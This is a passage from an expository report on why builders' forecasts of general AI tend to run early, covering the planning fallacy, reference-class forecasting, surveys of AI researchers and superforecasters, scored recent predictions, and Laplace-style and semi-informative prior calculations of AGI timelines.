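Recalling the past barely helped. Applying those memories to the new assignment removed the bias, but the predictions were no closer to the actual finishing times on average, because students who guessed too late now balanced those who guessed too early. Relying entirely on their records would have made students much too pessimistic, since they remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline but finished this assignment well ahead of it.

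In the last experiment, other students predicted when members of the first group would finish. They predicted 8.5 days on average, but the actual figure was 6.8. Their errors were at least as large as those of the people doing the work, but were overestimates rather than underestimates.

### How solid is the finding?

Later researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*. But *Self-regulation of time* (2022) reports disagreement over whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. The kind of task may matter, since people often overestimate jobs that take a few minutes.

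Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (2018) points out that the inside and outside view explanation assumes people remember how long earlier tasks took but ignore it. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014) suggests that people may instead use their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, a builder who relies on his memory will still underestimate, and would do better to consult written records. The same paper describes correcting people's memories as one of the few methods that have made predictions more accurate as well as less biased.

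Some proposed cures have failed when retested. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2004 that students stopped being overoptimistic about a coming exam after listing reasons they might do badly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and didn't find the effect, but they presented the result only as a conference poster.

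Most of this evidence comes from students doing tasks that take days or weeks. It is good evidence that honest people make biased plans, but planners can't use it to decide what percentage to add to the estimate for a ten-year research project. They need records of large projects to do that.

### A few projects do most of the damage

*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) cites a study of 4,000 software projects in which overestimates were as common as underestimates. The median overrun was about 0%, so a typical project took about as long as planned, but a few took so much longer that the mean overrun was 107%.

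People underestimate how long their projects will take because a project can finish early only by less than its planned length, but it can run late by almost any amount. A 30-hour task that takes ten times as long as planned overruns by 270 hours, while finishing in a tenth of the time saves only 27. A long delay also leaves more time for other things to go wrong. The Sagrada Família in Barcelona, begun in the 1880s, was still unfinished when the Spanish Civil War and both world wars broke out.

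Estimates for separate steps often add up to too little. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a project with 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more, yet the project took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723. A builder who listed six missing insights and added up the most likely time for each would usually get too short a total, even if each estimate were unbiased.

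Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, found a similar pattern in costs. In 2011 he and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 information technology projects cost an average of 27% more than planned. About one in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. Managers can hire more people when a project is in trouble, so an overrun in person-years doesn't translate directly into years of delay.

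### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the original version, which Kahneman and Lovallo proposed in 2003. A planner collects similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares his own project with them. Flyvbjerg simplified this by comparing predicted and actual costs in a large sample of projects, which gives a percentage to add to new estimates. On his advice, the British transport ministry began in 2004 to add 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project if it accepted an even chance of going over budget, and 57% if it accepted only a one-in-five chance. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association has recommended using the method alongside traditional methods for non-routine projects.

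Kahneman and Tversky's own procedure gives more weight to the planner's knowledge of his project. He makes his estimate as usual, then moves it towards the average of the reference class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average).

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and results. The planner should use the class average if past predictions have been worthless (ρ = 0) and keep his own estimate if they have been perfect (ρ = 1). With an estimate of ten years, a class average of twenty and ρ = 0.6, the corrected estimate is 14 years. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this correction but said nobody had yet tested it systematically.

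Now suppose a builder plans to finish a general AI in ten years. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate their own method with a distribution in which half of similar jobs take less than 130% of the estimated time, and 90% take less than 200%. The builder's corrected median is then 13 years and his 90th percentile is 20. If the overruns follow a log-normal distribution, the spread is

σ = ln(2.0 / 1.3) / 1.28 ≈ 0.34,

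and his chance of finishing within ten years is about 22%.

This assumes that he finishes eventually. If 40% of such projects fail, as Fox estimated for curriculum teams, the builder has only a 60% chance of ever finishing. He reaches an even chance of being done when five-sixths of the successful projects would have finished (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5), which is about 18 years away. The possibility of failure therefore adds more to his median than the correction for lateness did. There is no longer a 90th percentile, because his chance of finishing never reaches 90%.

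### Hofstadter's law

A builder who has made such a correction may still be late. Douglas Hofstadter described this in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), while discussing computer chess. In the early days, people expected a program to be world champion in ten years, but ten years later the title seemed more than ten years away. He summed this up as Hofstadter's law, which holds that work takes longer than expected, even for someone who has allowed for the law.

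According to Hofstadter's law, a project always takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. This is a joke, but the problem is real, because any allowance for delay is itself an estimate. Someone who doubles his estimate from ten years to twenty may feel he has dealt with the uncertainty, but he has no better evidence for the doubling than he had for the ten years. If the law were literally true, though, no estimate could ever be long enough. Hofstadter published it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 18 years later, so an estimate of twenty years would have been long enough for chess. In the same book he wrongly guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, which made the chess problem look much harder than it was.

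### Fusion and the human genome

Fusion research is a well-known example of a programme that ran late. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. A laboratory in California first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel in December 2022, and there is still no fusion power station. When governments signed the agreement to build ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, in 2006, they expected it to start up in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed to begin research in 2034 and to run it on its full fuel mixture in 2039. The planned time from the agreement to the start of operation has grown from ten years to 28, although the machine planned for 2034 is more complete than the one planned for 2016.

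The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In April 2003, its leaders announced that they had finished, more than two years early and within budget.

The main difference is that the genome researchers already had a method. In 1977, Frederick Sanger had published a way to read DNA, which the researchers needed to make faster and cheaper. Fusion researchers knew that fusion releases energy, since it powers the sun, but didn't know how to keep the hot gas stable for long enough. They discovered many of the difficulties only by building larger machines, each of which took years. The genome researchers also knew how much work they had, about three billion letters of DNA, and could divide it among laboratories.

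Money and competition also affected how long projects took. In 1976, American fusion researchers drew up plans for several rates of progress, but the faster plans needed much more money than the researchers got. The genome researchers had steadier funding, and they sped up after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first.

The genome project looked badly behind schedule for most of the time it ran. After eight years the laboratories had sequenced only a few per cent of the genome, and at their average speed the whole of it would have taken more than a century. They finished because sequencing was getting much faster, but their 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, which other researchers didn't complete until 2022.

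A builder's ten-year plan for general AI looks very different depending on which record he compares it with:

| Past cases | Actual time as a multiple of the estimate | Ten-year plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, as announced in 2003 | 0.8 | 8 years |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example, median | 1.3 | 13 years |
| Student theses, average | 1.6 | 16 years |
| The worst sixth of information technology projects, average | 1.7 | 17 years |
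| ITER, to the start of research as now planned | 2.8 | 28 years |
| Curriculum teams that finished, against an estimate of two years | 3.5–5 | 35–50 years |

Choosing the reference class is therefore a judgement that can affect the estimate more than anything in the original plan. Someone taking the outside view can still reach an optimistic estimate by choosing the Human Genome Project as the comparison, or a pessimistic one by choosing ITER.

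### Honest error and strategic understatement

The students had little to gain from giving early dates, but many people who estimate large projects benefit from low estimates. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of public works may deliberately understate cost and time to win approval. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast, the average overrun was 28%, and forecasts hadn't improved in seventy years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, and concluded that lying better explained the low forecasts.

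The Waterloo experiments weaken that argument, because they show that honest people also fail to learn from their own delays. The lack of improvement fits both explanations. Private estimates that were longer than public ones would be better evidence of lying, as would forecasts that improved when planners lost money by being wrong. Kahneman and Tversky say that people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for it.

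A funder can also end up with an estimate that is too short even when nobody is biased or lying. Suppose five teams would each need ten years, and their estimates scatter around ten with a standard deviation of three. The shortest of the five estimates will be about six and a half years on average. If the funder picks the team that gave it, the project will probably run more than three years late.

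Someone correcting a published date may not need to know why the builder underestimated, as long as the past projects used for comparison had the same mixture of mistakes and incentives. The reason matters a great deal to the builder, who can correct an honest mistake by checking his records. If he is understating the time on purpose, he already has a better estimate and isn't sharing it.

### Does the correction apply to general AI?

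Yudkowsky, who in 2001 expected his institute to finish by about 2010, later recommended the outside view. In *Planning Fallacy* he warns that the resulting estimate will sound "hideously long" and ignore everything special about the project, and tells readers to accept it anyway. But he recommends this for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, and nobody has yet finished a general AI that could serve as a comparison.

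Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique forecast, for which an expert has almost nothing but the inside view. They suggested that projects too different to compare by length or cost could still be compared by the percentage by which they overran. Forecasters could then use overruns on software projects or theses to correct a ten-year AI plan, but this assumes that AI builders' plans are about as realistic as those of programmers and students.

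Nobody has finished building a general AI, which is a reason to make a larger correction to any estimate. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Hawkins all passed their dates without finishing, so their overruns are still growing. An average calculated from finished projects leaves out cases like these, just as the thesis average left out the four students who hadn't submitted. Builders also may not know the right method yet, which is a reason for an even larger correction. Most overrun statistics come from people who knew how to do the job, as planners of railways and payroll systems generally do. Cyc's staff did far more work than Lenat had planned and still fell short. Builders who think today's methods are nearly sufficient can reasonably compare their work with the genome project. Sutton and Byrnes think an essential method is missing, so they should expect a timeline more like that of fusion.

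The growth of computing power is a reason to make a smaller correction. An AI project often gets easier while it is behind schedule, which is much less true of a railway. Suppose a builder needs eight times as much computing power as he thought. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, he can buy it for the same money by waiting three doublings, or six years. The genome researchers benefited from cheaper sequencing in much the same way, though they also helped to bring it about. Cheaper computing helps a builder who is missing an idea only by letting him run more experiments.

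The correction is also smaller for the field as a whole than for any one builder. In the example above, with a 40% risk of failure, a team with a ten-year plan has about a 13% chance of finishing on time. If five such teams worked independently, the chance that at least one would finish within ten years would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Real laboratories use similar methods, hire one another's staff and could all be missing the same thing, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a builder who is far too optimistic about his own project can be roughly right about when somebody will succeed.

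The planning fallacy concerns people who imagine the steps of their own work and underestimate the obstacles. Legg got 2028 mainly by extrapolating trends in computing power and data, so there is little justification for multiplying his predicted wait by 1.3, though the extrapolation might be wrong for other reasons.

The estimate Hassabis gave in October 2026, two to three years, is closer to a plan. Multiplying it by 1.3 gives roughly two and a half to four years, and doubling it gives four to six. Even the record of Fox's curriculum teams, the worst in the table, would make it 7 to 15 years. For a two-and-a-half-year estimate to become twenty-five years, the project would have to take ten times as long as planned. Few ordinary projects run that late, so anyone who thinks Hassabis is wrong by decades needs a further reason, such as the belief that his laboratory is missing an essential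 method.

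## Have builders forecast worse than other people?

The Waterloo students tended to guess too early for their own work and too late for one another's. If general AI is similar, builders should name earlier dates than onlookers do and should be wrong more often. Researchers have collected predictions about AI for years, so the first claim is fairly easy to check. The second is much harder to check because predictions with early dates have already failed, while those with distant dates can't be tested yet.

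### Ninety-five predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year to compare them.

Stuart Armstrong chose a single date for each prediction by hand. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the 50% year if someone gave probabilities. If a prediction concerned a machine somewhat below human ability or far above it, he did not adjust the date, because the list had about as many of each. He had to judge what people meant by phrases like "within thirty years", which could be a range with a midpoint of fifteen years or a deadline of thirty.

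The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common, but many predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

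Nobody had built a human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, however good the reasoning behind it. The resemblance between the failed predictions and the later ones shows that people have long expected to wait a similar number of years, but it doesn't show that the later predictions will fail too.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About a sixth would have done so if the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, gives a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait.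 If the theory were true, 30-year-olds would predict waits several decades longer than 70-year-olds, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

### A mislabelled column

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, which marked the 62 predictions based on expert intuition, whether the predictor's own or someone else's.

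An AI researcher who supported his predicted date with a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel was in the non-expert group. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article that Minsky disowned, was in the expert group. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

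Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation. AI Impacts had also cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Their median year | 10–25 years ahead (all periods) | Over 75 years ahead (all periods) |
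|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median AGI researcher, from the group closest to this report's builders, expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median among other AI researchers. These medians are rough, partly because AI Impacts recorded 2060 for anyone who said only that AI would exist by 2060, even though that person may have expected it much sooner. The groups are also small, and Grace's colleague Paul sorted people into them quickly, using what he knew of their work and some online searches.

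### Why do builders expect it sooner?

*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) offers three explanations for the 18-year gap. AGI researchers may be overoptimistic about their own projects, as the planning fallacy would predict. They may know something that the rest of the field hasn't yet learned. Or people who already thought general AI was close may have been more likely to start working on it.

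If people who expect general AI soon are more likely to become builders, there could be a large gap between builders' forecasts and other people's even if everyone reasoned equally well. Suppose a hundred equally well-informed people each expect general AI in a different year, from 2030 to 2129. If the ten with the earliest dates become builders, the builders' median will be about 2034 and everyone else's about 2084, although nobody has misjudged their own project. The builders could still be right, but their agreement would not be evidence of that, since only people who expected early dates became builders.

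AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection bias makes AGI researchers' predictions at most about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. Most of the correction should apply to the AGI researchers, because they are the smaller group. They also made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, so any average of published dates will tend to be too early.

People who volunteer predictions also differ from people who predict only when asked. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that about half the surveys gave later dates. The typical difference was roughly a decade.

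All three explanations would produce similar curves for the groups, so the shapes of the curves may not show which explanation is right, although Grace thought they might. Other evidence could separate them. If selection explains the gap, builders should have held short timelines before they joined the field. If builders know more, they should be better than others at predicting what AI will do next year. If the planning fallacy is responsible, they should be more optimistic about their own project than about their rivals'. Carmack doesn't fit that last pattern, since he rated the field's chances far above his own.

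Builders and other researchers are still divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the largest AI laboratories in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth.

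### Always twenty years away

The cluster of predictions around twenty years looks like a lasting bias. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between the date of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait is only 0.13, so people hardly changed how far ahead they placed human-level AI over the decades. The exceptions are the six predictions from before 1980, all of which were shorter than the overall median of thirty years.

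But someone could say "twenty years" every year of his life without making a mistake. Suppose general AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.5% chance of happening in any year, however long people have already looked for it. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is 0.965ᵗ, and the median wait is the value of t that makes this one half:

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.965 ≈ 19.5 years.

The chance that the discovery has happened therefore passes 50% during the twentieth year, which is the median. If ten years go by without it, each coming year still has a 3.5% chance, and the median is still twenty years away. The single most likely year is always the next one, because the discovery can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then.

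Predicting the same wait year after year is sensible when the missing piece is an idea. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions of insight from predictions of "grind", where people know what work remains. Insights are hard to predict, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will solve a famous problem. But a builder who is working through a plan can't defend an unchanged forecast this way. If he needed twenty years in 2006 and had completed half the plan by 2016, he should have needed ten more. If he still said twenty, the plan was wrong.

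One way to tell the two apart is to ask for probabilities at several dates as well as a median. Someone who believes in a constant 3.5% chance each year should give about 16% within five years, 30% within ten and 76% within forty. A forecaster who says "twenty years" but rules out the next five does not believe in a constant chance, and may have a plan in mind.

A forecaster should also take account of years without success, because nobody knows the true yearly chance and those years are evidence that it is low. Someone in 1956 who thought the yearly chance was equally likely to be 7% or 1% would have expected a median wait of about 22 years. If the chance were 7%, the probability of success by 1976 would have been more than three in four, so after 20 years of failure his confidence in that figure should have fallen from 50% to about 22%. He should then have expected a median wait of about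 46 further years. If he still said 20, he would have needed to point to enough progress to make up for the two decades without success.

If the field had had a 3.5% chance of success in every year since 1950, it would have had a 93% chance of succeeding by 2026. A constant chance of this size is therefore hard to believe, though not impossible. The chance could also have started very low and risen as computers improved.

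We can't learn much by counting failed predictions of general AI, because they all concern the same event. If a thousand people had predicted in 1980 that AI would arrive by 2000, their thousand failures would be hardly more informative than one. To learn whether someone forecasts well, we need their predictions about many different events, most of which have to be nearer and smaller than general AI.

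### What AI researchers say when asked

Surveys avoid relying on volunteers, but the first ones were small. Twenty-one people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on general intelligence, answered questions about when human-level AI would arrive, and AI Impacts gives their median as 2040. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

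Grace and her colleagues have run four much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. They conducted the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, reports that they sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake.

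| Survey taken | Responses | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The researchers' date for every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Part of the first jump may come from a change in the sample. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the first two surveys covered authors from two conferences, whereas the later ones covered six venues. Shane Legg kept his date of 2028 over those eight years, while the researchers' date came 19 years closer to it. Most of the field has therefore moved toward the builders' view, though this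 doesn't show that the builders are right.

The unexplained gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations has narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 56. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the two questions as different wordings of the same one and combined the answers to the 2023 survey. This gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He argues that a range like this describes what the researchers think better than either median does. Quoting only the earlier date, for tasks, leaves out the researchers' later answer to nearly the same question.

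The researchers' answers have other problems. In 2022 they thought AI would be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. In 2023 they changed that to 2025, but according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, AI may already have been able to do it in 2023. The 2023 respondents also gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047. Those tasks include AI research, so the chance of AI being able to do that job would have to rise by at least 40 percentage points in four years.

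The surveys cover people who publish, and the leading companies now publish much less. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents staff at those companies. Its respondents are therefore mainly well-informed people who aren't building a general AI themselves. Their answers were more than 18 months old when the survey came out.

A newer poll got very different answers, but it is much weaker evidence of what the field thinks, because its sample was small and there is no indication of how respondents were chosen. The website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take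 a fundamental breakthrough. These groups overlap, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is here or less than about five years away.

### People who forecast for its own sake

Superforecasters have shown some skill at forecasting by doing unusually well in tournaments on political and economic events, and most have no project of their own to defend. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to 80,000 Hours, a group of superforecasters that year put the chance of AGI by 2048 at only 25%. But they didn't know much about AI, and developers soon increased the computing power used for training by more than the superforecasters had predicted.

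The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's estimates from spring 2026. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

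These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, though people often quote them without that condition. The experts' median chance of that was 80%, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not is after 2050. The standard is also demanding, because the machine has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, adds that it can cost at most five times as much as a person.

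The panel's answers are also easy to misread. Nobody can measure objectively whether AI progress has been "rapid", so the institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would say so in 2030. It first published the experts' average answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if he expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. Critics objected to the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected it.

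Lee contrasts the panel with the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual *State of AI Report* ended in October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027". The report did not define AGI, so Benaich will have trouble grading that prediction. He grades his own predictions, and of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

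In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
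|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
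| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on employment and economic output | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's figures mostly agree with other sources. Press reports from August 2026 put Anthropic's yearly revenue rate above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion, which fits his total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concludes from recent test scores that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

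In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. So the September score probably comes from a somewhat different test than the one people made forecasts about in 2025. Correct solutions fail when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may have raised scores. Todd's conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the best score had already passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

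He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he only half believed that this would last. He also hadn't fully appreciated that test scores tend to multiply over time rather than rise by a fixed amount. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% will reach 64% after four more doublings, but someone who adds two points each time would expect 12%.

The company leaders' record looks worse on other lists. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had graded five forecasts by September and judged only one correct. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. But the site picks the loudest predictions, and five cases are too few for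 a meaningful failure rate.

Amodei's missed prediction is a useful test of Todd's rule. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, his prediction was running late by about as much as Todd's rule allows, but it was probably much further off if he meant all code.

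### Has AI solved a famous mathematics problem?

In Todd's most striking example, the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the solution is right, the researchers' median date was almost three decades too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

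Nobody has yet formally validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years. The Clay institute pays the prize only after a published solution has stood for two years and won general acceptance, so an official verdict can't come before the autumn of 2028. Other difficult proofs have looked convincing for months before a specialist found a gap.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This almost rules out errors of logic, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians cared about. OpenAI has said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

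The researchers' forecast would probably have been much too late even if the Navier–Stokes proof failed. The question covered long-standing problems in general, and a few of the machine-checked results may qualify. Mathematicians would have to decide whether those problems were important enough. The same difficulty left Simon's 1957 prediction about theorems open to argument for decades.

### From benchmarks to general AI

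Todd's comparison is the best available evidence that being close to the work helps builders forecast. But it covers only 18 months, and one person chose the questions and judged the answers. Todd has argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He is open about his own mistakes, though, and two of his five formal forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

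The questions also aren't independent. When AI improves faster than expected, scores in mathematics and programming rise together and revenue follows, so five underestimates may reflect a single surprise. The groups that underestimated progress between 2025 and 2026 might have looked too optimistic if the faster trend had ended in 2025.

Most of the questions concern tests and revenue, and people could predict those badly but still be right about general AI. Erdil, for example, could accept nearly every result in Todd's comparison and still expect general AI to take decades. The forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on jobs or economic output, which are closer to what many people expect general AI to change.

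The leaders' small errors over six months may also be weak evidence of how accurate their longer forecasts are. When the head of a laboratory predicts what AI will do in six months, he has often already seen an early version of the system that will do it, but nobody has yet seen the system he is predicting for 2030.

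## How can the remaining time be calculated?

Some people have tried to calculate the remaining time instead of relying on intuition about the technology. They have started from the years already spent without success, the computing power of the brain, a list of things that still have to happen, or the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Their dates run from 2027 to well beyond 2100, and each depends mostly on one or two assumptions.

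### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if he knows only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that the person at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

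The rule works just as well for a run of failures. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers have gone 70 years without building a general AI, so the chance that they fail again next year is 71/72. If they do, the chance of failure the year after is 72/73, and so on. Over the next twenty years, the chance of failing every time is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91 ≈ 78%,

which leaves a 22% chance of success. The chance reaches one half after 71 years, in 2097. Under Laplace's rule the median wait is always one year longer than the time already spent, whereas someone who is certain of a 3.5% chance each year always has about twenty years to go.

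In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) did the same calculation with the 64 years to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then explained why this estimate should not be trusted. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years, a far bolder forecast than any in the Dartmouth proposal. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that confidence to 99%.

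Davidson kept the method but lowered the starting probability. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, and n years have since passed without success, the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an N of about 300, based on comparisons between AGI and other achievements. He listed 11 ambitious advances that scientific fields had eventually made, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the list containing only successes. He also compared AGI with notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year while they remain unsolved. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought any N from 100 to 1,000 reasonable.

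If N is 300, the chance of AGI in the twenty years from 2026 is 20/389, or about 5%. It is 11% if N is 100 and 2% if N is 1,000. The seventy years of failure hardly affect these figures, since they only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370 when N is 300. Anyone who gets a very low probability this way must have thought AGI extremely hard before the work began.

Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because thousands of researchers try more ideas in a year than ten do. Davidson therefore also counted 1% increases in the field's total research effort. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and he assumed AI research was growing by 11%, so each calendar year of AI research counted as about two and a half ordinary years of progress. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The formula then gives 40/498, or 8%, twice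 the 4% he got from counting calendar years.

Counting 1% increases in the computing power of the largest training run gave a probability of about 15%, because computing power had grown faster still. This figure depends on how much companies spend. Davidson's cautious case assumed the most expensive run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Davidson gave some weight to each way of counting and to AGI being impossible, and his overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

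A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", and that we can't learn anything about later attempts by inventing a probability for one. Davidson's answer was that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried a version in which researchers had to complete ten steps in order. AGI was much less likely in the early decades in that version, but after about fifty years the two versions' estimates agreed to within a factor of two.

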